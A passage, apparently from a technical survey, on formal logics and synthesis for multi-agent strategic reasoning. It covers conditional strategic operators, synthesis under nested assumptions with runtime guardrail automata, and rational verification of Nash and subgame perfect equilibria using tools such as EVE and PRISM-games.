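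The same approach works for several simpler logics. In *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism*, Li and Ju (2024) apply it to variants of Coalition Logic that drop some of its standard assumptions, such as that the agents' combined actions determine a single outcome.

Neither fragment covers the reactive or proactive operators, the ones that describe responses to another agent who isn't trying to help. The closest result is by Pavel Naumov and Yuan Yuan, who proved completeness for a logic of what a coalition can do once it knows another coalition's move. Apart from its treatment of knowledge, their operator is the reactive operator without a goal for A.

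Goranko and Ju also claim that ConStR is decidable and conjecture that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, but they leave the proofs to later work. Goranko (2022), in the talk *A Logic for Conditional Strategic Reasoning*, repeated that decidability could be proved without settling completeness. Goranko and Ju prefer ConStR to Strategy Logic partly because they expect it to require less computation. A suitable version of Strategy Logic can express all three operators, but satisfiability for full Strategy Logic is undecidable.

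Their last conjecture is that model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model. This seems right if the model has a table listing the outcome of every combination of actions, because an algorithm can evaluate each operator by trying every pair of joint actions for A and B, and there are never more pairs than cells in the table. The size of the table is the larger problem, since ten agents with three actions each require 59,049 cells for every state.

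### One round at a time

Goranko and Ju call this reasoning *local* because A's and B's actions last for one round. The goals φ and ψ may contain ConStR operators, so a formula can cover several rounds, but only as many as it has nested operators. Agents also choose their actions afresh at each operator. So no formula can express that an agent follows a long-term strategy such as grim trigger. Goranko and Ju plan to add temporal operators and point out that long-term reasoning will also require representing agents' commitments to strategies.

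In *CTL.STIT* (2010), Broersen had already proposed a logic with long-term strategies and a different kind of condition. "Stit" stands for "seeing to it that". The formula [A sstit]Fφ means that A is *now following* a strategy that ensures φ eventually holds, whatever the other agents do. Its truth depends on the strategies the agents are following as well as on the current state. ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ becomes ◇[A sstit]Fφ, where ◇ means "for some choice of strategies by all the agents". Broersen argues that every ATL formula can be translated this way.

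With such formulas, an ordinary "if" can state an assumption about another agent's behaviour. Broersen's example is that if agent 1 keeps a communication channel running, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement. The assumption is [1 sstit]G running, which ATL cannot express because it describes only what agent 1 is able to do. A statement about the strategies that all three are following would be

[1 sstit]G running → [1, 2, 3 sstit]F agreement.

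The obvious translation of "can" in the example, ◇[2, 3 sstit]F agreement, allows agent 1 to change its strategy too, so agents 2 and 3 would have to reach agreement even if agent 1 shut the channel down. The assumption then has no effect on what they must achieve. In Goranko and Ju's first table, the analogous formula [a sstit]X p → ◇[b sstit]X q is false whenever a plays a₁, even though b₂ is a good reply to a₁.

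For two agents, the dual operator solves this problem. ⟨a sstit⟩X q means that a's current strategy leaves q possible at the next step. If □ means "for every choice of strategies", the formula

□([a sstit]X p → ⟨a sstit⟩X q)

is true exactly when ConStR's reactive formula [a]β(p; ⟨b⟩q) is.

CTL.STIT can also describe a strategy as a list of conditions and results. If d holds after the opponent has defected, and C and D hold after A has cooperated or defected, A follows tit-for-tat when

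[A sstit]G((d → [A sstit]X D) ∧ (¬d → [A sstit]X C)).

This resembles Ramanujam and Simon's rules, except that the formula identifies an action by its result instead of its name. Broersen always attaches a temporal operator to the stit operator. If the two could be combined freely, the part of the logic that describes agency would be undecidable for three or more agents. He does not give a complete set of axioms for CTL.STIT.

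Assumptions are harder to use when each agent relies on the other. Suppose A can achieve φ if B is ensuring ψ, and B can achieve ψ if A is ensuring φ. Broersen asks whether A and B can then achieve both goals together, a question that also arises in assumption-based synthesis. In CTL.STIT, it does not follow that they can. If neither agent is currently ensuring anything, both conditionals are true because their "if" parts are false, even in a game where neither goal is reachable. Broersen sees intuitive reasons for adding this inference to the logic as a principle but leaves the question open.

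## Specifications that assume what other agents assume

When one agent's task depends on what another agent does, designers usually write the task as a single LTL formula, "assumption → guarantee". But this formula is also true whenever the assumption is false, so an agent can complete its task by making the assumption false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one in the last few minutes.

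### An agent that defeats its own assumption

Their technical example can be read as a client that makes requests (r) and a server that issues grants (g). The server may assume that the client makes infinitely many requests and never repeats a request before receiving a grant. In return, it should grant every request at the next step:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

GF r means that r holds infinitely often, and ¬r W g means that no request occurs until a grant does, or ever if no grant does. A server that never grants anything satisfies this formula because its assumption is then always false. If the client eventually stops making requests, the first half of the assumption is false. If it continues, it repeats a request without a grant, so the second half is false.

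One earlier repair, which Bloem and colleagues review, makes the server lose if it breaks a step-by-step rule before the client breaks one. This excludes the server that never grants, because it misses the grant due immediately after the first request. But if the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, G(r → F g), the server doesn't break it at any particular step, so never granting works again.

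The formula also requires nothing of an agent once the assumption has failed for other reasons. A flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals would still satisfy the formula if it stopped serving every plane when 100 or more arrived. Bloem and colleagues call this laziness and treat it as a separate defect.

### Assumptions as sets of strategies

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesis under Assumptions*, propose defining an assumption as a non-empty set of strategies for the other agent. The first agent then needs a strategy that achieves its goal against every strategy in that set. An LTL formula can still describe the set, which contains the other agent's strategies that make the formula true whatever the first agent does. If no such strategy exists, the formula is not a valid assumption.

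The client's formula fails this test, because no client can keep it true against a server that never grants. A designer could weaken the formula to require infinitely many requests only if a later grant follows each request. The client can keep this weaker formula true by making a request, waiting for a grant and then requesting again. A server that never grants now violates its guarantee while the assumption holds, so it no longer completes its task.

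Bloem and colleagues had already described this condition as a guideline from earlier work and called it "rather strong". It rules out any assumption that the other agent can satisfy only with the first agent's help. It does not prevent laziness either, since the first agent still has no obligations against strategies outside the set.

Even with a valid assumption, the new task differs from the implication. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a game in which agent b first decides whether to set y, and agent a then decides whether to set x. Agent a assumes y → x and wants y → ¬x. Agent b can guarantee y → x only by leaving y unset. Agent a's goal then holds whatever a does, so every strategy of a is acceptable under the assumption. But the strategy "set x" violates the implication if b sets y. The implication is stricter because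 it also covers runs in which b sets y without being able to guarantee the assumption, and the assumption still turns out to be true.

The same paper proves that if some strategy achieves the goal under a valid assumption, then some strategy, possibly a different one, satisfies the implication. A designer can therefore find a suitable strategy with ordinary LTL synthesis, and the problem is again 2EXPTIME-complete. Checking that the assumption is valid is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

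The proof relies on determinacy, which holds when the two agents take turns. *Synthesis under Assumptions* left open what happens when they move simultaneously, but a variant of the matching game shows that the result can fail in that case. Let a choose heads or tails while b chooses heads, tails or "pass". Agent a assumes that b passes or matches a's choice, and a's goal is that b passes. Agent b can guarantee the assumption only by passing, so every strategy of a succeeds under the assumption. But no strategy of a satisfies the implication, because b might choose the same side as a, which makes the assumption true and the goal false.

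### Nested assumptions

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (2026), extend this approach to any number of agents, whose assumptions may include what the other agents assume. Their specifications have two forms:

- Enforceᵥ(φ) is the set of agent v's strategies that make φ true whatever the others do.
- Enforceᵥ(φ, Θ) is the set of v's strategies that make φ true provided that every other agent uses a strategy from the set that Θ lists for it.

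Θ contains one Enforce expression for each other agent, and these can have assumptions of their own. With two agents and one level of assumption, Enforce_b(φ, (Enforce_a(ψ))) is non-empty exactly when b has a single strategy that achieves φ against every strategy of a that conforms to ψ. This is the Strategy Logic claim with ∃y before ∀x, which b can act on without knowing which of those strategies a uses. For single-round goals, it is ConStR's proactive ability.

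The example of Alice, Bob and Carl shows why nesting is useful. Alice cannot enforce a meeting with Carl on her own, because he could stay away. Enforce_Alice(F Alice meets Carl) is therefore empty, and if Bob uses it as his assumption about Alice, every strategy of his is trivially acceptable. Bob has to include Alice's own assumption that Carl will be in his office:

carl = Enforce_Carl(G Carl is in the office)

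alice = Enforce_Alice(F Alice meets Carl, (any Bob, carl))

bob = Enforce_Bob(F Bob meets Alice, (alice, carl))

"Any Bob" stands for Enforce_Bob(true), which allows all of Bob's strategies. One strategy that conforms to *bob* is to wait in the office. Alice must go there at some point, because that is the only way to meet a Carl who never leaves.

An agent's assumption about another agent can differ from that agent's actual specification. Suppose Carl's actual specification is to stay in the library. Agents see all moves from earlier rounds, so Alice discovers this after the first round. Her assumption can no longer be true, so her specification permits anything from then on. She may go home while Bob waits in the office forever, even though all three conform to their specifications. Two agents can also hold contradictory assumptions about a third, as when Bob expects Carl in the library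 and Alice expects him in the office.

Aminof and colleagues consider a manager who assigns tasks to autonomous agents without fully controlling them. The manager specifies what each agent is likely to pursue, which may differ from its assigned task because of the agent's biases. The manager doesn't need to inspect how an agent makes decisions, so the agent could be a machine-learning model. However, any guarantee about the whole system depends on whether the manager has described the agents correctly.

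An earlier version, *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025), takes the point of view of one agent, the protagonist. The protagonist assumes that each of its peers pursues its own goal, and that the peers rely only on the rules of their shared world, without knowing each other's goals. The paper synthesizes a strategy for the protagonist but doesn't verify the system as a whole.

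### From strategies to runs

A strategy is a tree because it specifies an action after every history, and histories branch with the other agents' moves. Checking sets of strategies directly therefore requires automata that read infinite trees. A run is a single branch of this tree, so a simpler word automaton can read it one step at a time.

To use word automata, Aminof and colleagues replace the assumed strategies with the runs they can produce. Let R(Θ) be the set of runs in which each of the other agents' moves could come from a strategy that Θ allows. They prove that an agent's strategy enforces φ under Θ exactly when it enforces

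(the run is in R(Θ)) → φ.

To prove this, suppose the strategy achieves φ against all strategies in Θ, and consider any run it can produce. If the run is in R(Θ), some strategies in Θ make the other agents' moves in it. Playing against those strategies produces exactly this run, so φ holds. If the run is not in R(Θ), the implication is vacuously true. Conversely, playing against strategies in Θ always produces a run in R(Θ), so an agent that enforces the implication achieves φ.

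This resembles the original flawed formula, but R(Θ) contains only runs that an agent keeping to the assumption could produce. The equivalence now holds for each strategy and doesn't require agents to take turns. In the game with "pass", R(Θ) contains only runs in which b passes, so a's goal follows immediately. R(Θ) no longer records which strategy produced which run, but the agent doesn't need to know this because it has to succeed against all those strategies.

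R(Θ) can exclude runs that satisfy the other agent's formula. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example F x → G y, where a controls x, and b controls y and must enforce the formula. A run in which neither agent ever sets its variable satisfies the formula, but no strategy that enforces the formula can produce this run, because b has to set y from the start in case a sets x later. The runs that b can produce while enforcing the formula are therefore exactly those that satisfy G y.

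In general, a run belongs to this set if it satisfies the formula and the agent could still have enforced the formula from every point in the run. The 2025 paper turns this into an algorithm that converts the formula into a deterministic automaton and solves a game from each state to check whether the agent can still force acceptance. If not, the algorithm redirects the state's outgoing transitions to a rejecting state that the run can never leave.

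For nested expressions, the algorithm starts with the innermost assumptions and works outwards. The automaton for an LTL formula of length n can have about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. Restricting it to the runs an agent can produce adds at most one state, but combining several automata multiplies their sizes. With a fixed number of agents and nesting depth H, the total is at most roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁺ᶜᴴ states, where c is a constant. This is still doubly exponential, so nesting does not raise the complexity class. Translating the problem into Strategy Logic would give an exponentially slower algorithm.

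### Four problems with the same complexity

The 2026 paper solves four problems with these automata and proves that all of them are 2EXPTIME-complete, or in the case of synthesis, solvable in doubly exponential time with a matching lower bound:

| Problem | Question | Why it is as hard as LTL synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Does a specification permit any strategy? | It includes ordinary LTL realizability, with the second agent as the environment |
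| Synthesis | What is one such strategy? | A solution also answers the realizability question |
| Model checking | Does φ hold in every run that conforming agents can produce together? | If φ is "false", the answer is yes exactly when some agent's specification permits no strategy |
| Guardrail | Has an agent made a move that no permitted strategy would have made? | Before the first move, the answer is yes exactly when the specification permits no strategy |

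To check realizability, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts the runs the agent's permitted strategies can produce, then checks whether there are any. To model check, it intersects the automata for all the agents and looks for a run that violates φ. Ordinary LTL model checking requires much less computation because its input is a finished system, whereas the input here is only a set of specifications, which may permit infinitely many strategies.

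Synthesis requires solving a game between the agent and a single opponent that combines all the other agents. Combining them doesn't make the task harder, because an enforcing strategy must already succeed however well the others coordinate. But the game must preserve what the agent sees. Groups of agents may move one after another within a round, so an agent may see some of the current moves but not others. To account for this, the algorithm delays the hidden moves until the next round of the game.

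If one agent's specification is impossible to satisfy, no run conforms to all the specifications, so every property passes model checking, including "false". The model-checking entry in the table shows this problem. A designer should therefore check that each specification is realizable before trusting the result for the whole system.

### Catching a violation during play

A guardrail automaton reads the moves as they occur and accepts a history when no permitted strategy of the agent could have produced it. It can run alongside the agents without access to their code, much like the runtime contracts developers use with language-model agents.

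Suppose agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls q, and both move simultaneously. Agent 1 has the specification Enforce₁(G(q → X p)): if agent 2 sets q, agent 1 must set p in the next round. Agent 1 can always do this, so the runs its permitted strategies can produce are exactly those that satisfy the formula. An automaton for these runs needs three states:

| State | Moves in the current round | Next state |
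|---|---|---|
| No duty (start) | Agent 2 leaves q unset | No duty |
| No duty (start) | Agent 2 sets q | Duty |
| Duty | Agent 1 sets p, agent 2 leaves q unset | No duty |
| Duty | Both set their atoms | Duty |
| Duty | Agent 1 leaves p unset | Violation |
| Violation | Any | Violation |

The algorithm looks for states from which no continuation can satisfy the specification. The only such state here, Violation, becomes the guardrail's accepting state. Suppose agent 2 sets q in round 1, both agents set their atoms in round 2, and neither does in round 3. The guardrail first accepts the history after round 3. Some permitted strategy could still have produced agent 1's moves through round 2, so the violation is agent 1's failure to set p in round 3.

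If p and q mean that the respective agents cooperate, this is the second half of *reciprocate* from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The guardrail could therefore flag grim trigger but never an unconditional cooperator.

A guardrail can report a violation while the formula might still turn out to be true. In F x → G y, suppose b leaves y unset in round 3. The formula will still hold if a never sets x, so a monitor that waits for the formula to become false would not report anything. The guardrail reports a violation immediately, because b has left the outcome to a and no enforcing strategy does that.

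For Enforce₁(F p), the guardrail never accepts any history, because however long agent 1 has waited, some permitted strategy waits exactly that long and then sets p. The strategy "never set p" is not permitted, but no finite observation can distinguish it from a strategy that sets p later. With a deadline, such as "set p within ten rounds", the guardrail can report a violation if p has not been set by the end of round ten.

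An assumption about the other agent can have the same effect as a deadline. Consider

α₁ = Enforce₁(F(p ∧ q), (Enforce₂(F q))).

Agent 1's goal is for p and q to occur in the same round, and it assumes that agent 2 will set q at some point. Agent 2 might set q only once, and agent 1 cannot predict when, so agent 1 must set p in every round until q has occurred. The guardrail can detect the first time agent 1 fails to do this.

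### Why recursive assumptions fail

In α₁, agent 1 assumes that agent 2 enforces F q unconditionally. It might seem more natural for each agent to assume that the other is pursuing the shared goal under the same kind of assumption:

x₁ = Enforce₁(F(p ∧ q), (x₂))

x₂ = Enforce₂(F(p ∧ q), (x₁))

The 2026 grammar doesn't allow an expression to appear inside its own assumption, and Aminof and colleagues explain why. A solution would be a pair of strategy sets that satisfies both equations at once. The obvious way to look for one is to start with all strategies and apply the equations repeatedly:

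| Step | x₁ and x₂ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All strategies | Starting point |
| 1 | No strategies | Neither agent can enforce the goal if the other may never set its atom |
| 2 | All strategies | The assumed set is empty, so every strategy succeeds trivially |
| 3 | No strategies | The assumed set again contains all strategies, as in step 1 |

The process alternates forever. Giving an agent more strategies to prepare for can reduce the set of its own strategies that succeed but never enlarge it, so each step tends to reverse the previous one. Aminof and colleagues consider keeping only the strategies that survive every step. In this example, both sets then become empty at step 1 and stay empty. If both agents could enforce their goals alone, the process would settle on the strategies that do so, and the assumptions would contribute nothing.

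The equations have solutions, but the iteration doesn't find them. In one, agent 1 sets p in every round until q occurs, and agent 2 sets q in some round as long as agent 1 has kept setting p. In another, the roles are reversed. If agent 1 follows the second solution and agent 2 follows the first, neither has to act in every round. Agent 1 may then set p only in round 1 and agent 2 may set q only in round 2, so p and q never occur in the same round.

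Aminof and colleagues compare this to choosing among several Nash equilibria. If neither agent can reach its goal alone, each has reason to keep to a solution that the other also follows, but they still need a way to agree on which one. Aminof and colleagues ask why agents that have such a way wouldn't simply agree on one pair of cooperative strategies. A recursive solution can even be dangerous for an agent that could reach its goal alone, because the solution may include strategies that fail if the other agent deviates.

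Finite nesting avoids the circle. Let agent 1 have the specification α₁ from above, and let agent 2 have

α₂ = Enforce₂(F(p ∧ q), (α₁)).

Every pair of conforming strategies now succeeds. Agent 1 keeps setting p until q occurs, and agent 2, which relies on this, must eventually set q. Agent 1's assumption is slightly wrong, since α₂ requires agent 2 to set q only if agent 1 keeps setting p, but the mistake is harmless here. The designer has decided that agent 1 waits and agent 2 chooses when to set q, which the recursive equations left open.

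### Tools

The 2025 paper calls its method "fully implementable", but neither it nor the 2026 paper reports an implementation. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), which is also theoretical, uses similar expressions for agents that carry out business processes in an environment that must follow a given process specification. The paper allows assumptions to refer to each other, which would raise the same difficulty as the equations above if the references were truly recursive.

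Designers can use tools such as ltlsynt, part of the automata library Spot, for ordinary LTL synthesis. ltlsynt can also check the strategy it produces against the formula. For two agents that take turns, the 2018 result lets a designer use such a tool with a single assumption. The designer checks that the other agent can enforce the assumption, then synthesizes a strategy for the implication. For nested assumptions, a tool would also have to compute which runs each agent's permitted strategies can produce.

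## Verifying what holds when every agent plays an equilibrium

The approach of Aminof and colleagues requires a designer to write down what each agent assumes about the others, whereas rational verification needs only the agents' goals. It assumes that the agents choose strategies that form a Nash equilibrium, then checks which properties hold in the runs those strategies produce.

Ordinary model checking considers every possible run, including runs in which agents act against their own interests. Wooldridge and colleagues give the example of eBay auctions, which have a fixed deadline. Many bidders wait until the last moment, but a model of what bidders *can* do allows bids at any time and does not predict late ones. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2017), in *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, add that agents with different owners have no common specification for the whole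 system, and that each agent is correct if it rationally pursues its own goal.

### Three questions about equilibria

Each agent's goal is an LTL formula, and each strategy is a deterministic Moore machine, so choosing one strategy per agent determines a single run. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent whose goal fails in that run could achieve that goal by changing only its own strategy.

| Problem | Question |
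|---|---|
| Non-Emptiness | Does the system have a Nash equilibrium? |
| E-Nash | Does φ hold in the run of at least one equilibrium? |
| A-Nash | Does φ hold in the runs of all equilibria? |

All three problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, like LTL synthesis. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) notes that Non-Emptiness is this hard even with two agents, and that it is undecidable with three or more agents who have imperfect information.

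An algorithm for Non-Emptiness can also solve E-Nash. The reduction adds two agents, c and d, who control new variables p and q respectively. Agent c's goal is φ ∨ (p ↔ q), and agent d's is φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). If φ holds, both goals are satisfied. If φ fails, c needs the variables to match and d needs them to differ, so one agent is always dissatisfied and can gain by flipping its variable. The enlarged system therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one in which φ holds.

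One can solve A-Nash for φ by solving E-Nash for ¬φ and reversing the answer. If the system has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is "yes" for every φ, so a designer should check Non-Emptiness first.

### A run that depends on a threat

Suppose agent a operates a server, and agent b sends requests to it. In every round, b chooses whether to send a request while a chooses whether to block traffic. A request gets through if a is not blocking in the next round. The goals are

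γ_a = GF ¬block

γ_b = F(request ∧ X ¬block).

Agent a has to open the server infinitely often, and agent b needs one request to get through. Here are three possible runs:

| Run | a's goal | b's goal | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b requests in round 1, a never blocks | True | True | Yes, since neither can gain |
| b never requests, a never blocks | True | False | Yes, if a threatens to block |
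| b requests and a blocks in every round | False | False | No, since a gains by opening the server |

The run without requests or blocking is an equilibrium run only if a's strategy is conditional. If a never blocks, even after a request, b gains by sending one. But suppose a leaves the server open until b makes a request and then blocks forever. A request in round 5 then achieves nothing, because a blocks from round 6 on.

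Agent b has no comparable threat. Agent a's goal depends only on a's own moves, so a can always achieve it and it holds in every equilibrium. The A-Nash answer for GF ¬block is therefore "yes", whereas the answer in ordinary model checking is "no" because of the run with permanent blocking. For the property that no request ever gets through, G(request → X block), the answer is "yes" for E-Nash and "no" for A-Nash.

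### Which runs an equilibrium can sustain

The general argument resembles the folk theorem, with temporal goals instead of payoffs. Each state records the situation in the game and the progress of every goal. A state is *punishing* for agent j if the other agents have strategies that prevent j's goal from there on, whatever j does. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a run that eventually repeats can arise in equilibrium exactly when, for every agent j whose goal fails, any deviation by j at any point leads to a punishing state for j.

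The condition is necessary because, from a state that is not punishing, j can answer any strategies the others use with one that achieves its goal. It could therefore follow the run to that state and then deviate.

Gutierrez and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient by constructing the strategies. Each agent's machine stores the current state, the position in the agreed run and the name of any deviator. As long as nobody has deviated, the agent plays its part in the run. If another agent j deviates, the machine stores j's name, and from the next round on the agent plays its part in punishing j. The construction does not specify what happens when two agents deviate at once, because Nash equilibrium concerns only deviations by a single agent.

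Punishment always begins one round after the deviation. If b's goal were F(request ∧ ¬block), b could achieve it by making a request in any round in which a was not already blocking. Agent a could no longer deter that first request, so the run without requests or blocking would not be an equilibrium run.

The proof leads to an algorithm:

1. Translate each goal into a deterministic automaton and combine the automata with the system.
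2. Guess which agents achieve their goals.
3. For every other agent j, compute the punishing states. Delete all other states, and all joint moves from which j could escape punishment by deviating.
4. Search the remainder for a run that satisfies the goals of all the agents guessed to succeed.

The algorithm finds the punishing states for j by solving a game between j and the other agents. In each round, the other agents choose first and j sees their choice. This extra information does not change which states are punishing, because a punishment has to work against every move j might make.

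The server example has four possible guesses. No state is punishing for a, so the algorithm rules out the two guesses in which a fails. If it guesses that only a succeeds, it deletes the states in which a request has got through and can then find the run without requests. If it guesses that both succeed, it deletes nothing and can find the run in which b's first request gets through.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states of the original system, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, 2022) calls this complexity a key barrier to wider use and studies simpler goals, including GR(1) formulas. These have the form "if certain conditions each hold infinitely often, then certain others do too", and using them avoids the most computationally demanding part of the translation into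 automata.

### How equilibria depend on what agents observe

When one of three or more agents deviates, the others have to know which one it was. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) shows what can go wrong in a game where agent 1 wants p to hold at some point, agent 2 wants q to hold at some point, and agent 3 wants neither ever to hold. If agents 1 and 2 keep to the agreed run, the game goes to a state where p and q remain false forever. If agent 1 deviates in the first round, the game goes to state s, and if agent 2 deviates, it goes to s′.

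At either state, agent 3 can stop agent 1 or agent 2, but the move that stops one might let the other succeed. Agent 3 therefore plans to stop agent 1 at s and agent 2 at s′. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can gain by deviating alone, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

The states s and s′ are bisimilar, meaning they have the same facts and the same possible futures, so many verification tools would merge them to save memory. After the merger, if agent 3 observes only states, it cannot tell who deviated. Whichever agent it plans to stop, the other can gain by deviating, so the game no longer has an equilibrium.

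If strategies can also depend on the actions taken, agent 3 still knows whom to punish, and the equilibrium survives. The effect of a merger depends on what strategies may use:

| Strategies depend on | Do mergers of bisimilar states preserve equilibria? | Equilibrium before merger | Equilibrium after merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past states | Not in general | Yes | No |
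| Facts true at past states | Yes | No | No |

The last two columns refer to the three-agent game. Strategies that depend on past states are the most common kind in logic and computer science. For these strategies, the paper proves that mergers are safe only in special cases, including certain two-agent games. This result also applies to subgame perfect equilibria.

More information never destroys an equilibrium. The other agents' fixed strategies already determine how the run will unfold, so an agent that could gain by using information about past actions could also gain without it. But extra information can create new equilibria by making new punishments possible. It may therefore change the answer to E-Nash from "no" to "yes" and, if some equilibrium existed before, the answer to A-Nash from "yes" to "no". A designer has to model correctly what the deployed agents will observe. If the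 agents can see that a file has changed but not who changed it, a model in which they see each other's actions may have equilibria that rely on punishments they cannot carry out.

### Threats that an agent would not want to carry out

Nash equilibrium allows the server's threat to block forever, even though carrying it out would make a's own goal fail. Once b has sent a request, a would do better to block for one round and then reopen the server.

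Subgame perfect equilibrium, which must hold after every history, rules this threat out but allows a milder one. Suppose a blocks exactly in the rounds that follow a request, and b never sends a request. After any history, a blocks at most once more and achieves its goal. If no request has got through yet, b cannot change that by deviating. These strategies are therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium with the same run as before.

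Here the forgiving strategy is credible and permanent punishment is not, the reverse of the earlier result for tit-for-tat and the repaired grim trigger. The difference comes from the goals. Agent a only needs the server to be open infinitely often, so a single round of blocking does not affect whether a achieves its goal.

Even in this equilibrium, b has no positive reason to cooperate. It fails whether or not it sends requests, so it might as well send one in every round. Agent a would then block in every round after the first and miss its goal.

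This matters for a designer who controls only one agent. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies a controller that must enforce a property among rational agents. If a's strategy is fixed as "block after each request", every strategy of b is a rational response, including requesting forever. GF ¬block therefore fails this check, although it holds in every equilibrium of the original game. If a never blocks, a achieves its goal whatever b does, but b's requests get through.

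Subgame perfect equilibria require threats to be credible. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has such an equilibrium that gives each agent a payoff within specified limits. The result covers parity games, which LTL goals produce when translated into automata, and mean-payoff games, in which agents maximize a long-run average. The complexity is much lower than 2EXPTIME partly because the input already contains the translated goals.

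Subgame perfect equilibria do not always exist in mean-payoff games. If a controller's strategy leaves the other agents without any equilibrium, it passes every check on their rational responses, because there are no such responses to check. Brice calls this "the temptation of chaos". The same defect appears in the server that never grants a request and so makes its assumption about the client false.

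Brice's remedy is to check the property against responses that are as rational as possible. These are approximate equilibria in which, after any history, no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. For mean-payoff games, the revised problem is complete for Pᴺᴾ, also written Δ₂ᴾ, the class that appeared in the results on natural strategies.

### EVE and a data-sharing protocol

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented their algorithm in the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). The user specifies each agent with an LTL goal and rules of the form "if this condition holds, the agent may change its variables in this way." EVE solves the three decision problems and can construct equilibrium strategies. These strategies can depend on past actions, so merging bisimilar states is safe. On the three-agent game with merged states, EVE finds an equilibrium, while PRALINE and MCMAS,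 which do not use past actions, find none.

In one case study, several servers keep copies of the same data. Each server is either serving clients or "gossiping", which means exchanging updates. A server that is serving clients may keep doing so or start gossiping. When at least two servers are gossiping, they go back to serving clients in the next round. Every server's goal is to gossip infinitely often.

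A server that served clients forever and never updated its data would fail its goal. It could achieve the goal by starting to gossip, so no server does this in equilibrium. EVE also confirms that in every equilibrium at least one server serves clients infinitely often. This second property doesn't depend on rationality, because the rules prevent all the servers from gossiping forever, so an ordinary model checker could have confirmed it.

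The table gives running times on a desktop computer with a two-hour limit. The "Existence" column is for Non-Emptiness, and the other columns are for A-Nash.

| Servers | States | EVE, existence | EVE, A-Nash | PRALINE, A-Nash | MCMAS, A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.09 s | 0.26 s | 27.9 s | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 16 | 0.42 s | 1.41 s | 549 s | 3,273 s |
| 5 | 32 | 2.30 s | 25.8 s | Over 2 h | Over 2 h |
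| 6 | 64 | 16.6 s | 336 s | Over 2 h | Over 2 h |
| 7 | 128 | 203 s | Over 2 h | Over 2 h | Over 2 h |

EVE is clearly faster from four servers on, but the comparison on A-Nash puts the other tools at a disadvantage because they do not support it directly, so the researchers had to add the two extra agents from the reduction. PRALINE takes 10 seconds for five servers when it only checks whether an equilibrium exists. MCMAS can express equilibria through Strategy Logic, but it considers only memoryless strategies and may therefore miss punishments that require memory.

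Another experiment shows more clearly why a designer might want E-Nash. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each wants to reach the other's corner. Each robot must move in every round, so it can wait only by moving back and forth between free cells. EVE checks whether some equilibrium avoids collisions. On 7 × 7 grids with 21 randomly placed obstacles, the check took 49 seconds on average. The slowest step in these experiments was translating the goals and the system into a parity game, as expected from the complexity analysis.

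### PRISM-games and numerical payoffs

EVE cannot represent a robot's goal of saving energy or a network that loses one message in a hundred. PRISM-games handles such problems with stochastic games, in which chance affects what happens next and agents may randomize their actions. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended the tool to simultaneous moves and to equilibria between two agents or two coalitions. For example, a user can check whether two robots have equilibrium strategies that keep their combined expected energy use below some limit.

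The tool looks for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or the lowest total cost. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays well only if others cooperate too. Agent 1 faces a coalition of two agents, and the first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff:

| | Neither coalition member cooperates | One cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
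| Agent 1 does not cooperate | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

The game has three equilibria. In the first, nobody cooperates, and the payoffs are 2 and 4. In the second, agent 1 cooperates with probability 4/9 and both coalition members cooperate with probability 1/3, which yields the same expected payoffs. In the third, everyone cooperates, and the payoffs are 6 and 9. PRISM-games selects full cooperation because its total payoff of 15 is the highest. The verification result applies to the actual agents only if they also play that equilibrium.

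For a game with a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm works backwards. It finds the best equilibrium in every possible final state, adds its expected value to the payoffs of the round before, and repeats. Suppose a second stag hunt follows the first with probability 1/2. The second is worth 6 and 9, so it adds 3 and 4.5 to every cell of the first hunt's payoff table. Full cooperation is still the best equilibrium, now with payoffs of 9 and 13.5.

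Because the algorithm finds an equilibrium in every state, the result is subgame perfect and contains no empty threats. But the algorithm excludes some credible threats too. After a deviation in the first stag hunt, the agents could switch to the non-cooperative equilibrium in the second, and no single agent or coalition would gain by refusing. The algorithm never uses this punishment because it always continues with the equilibrium with the highest total. For games without a fixed end, PRISM-games approximates the values by repeating the calculation.

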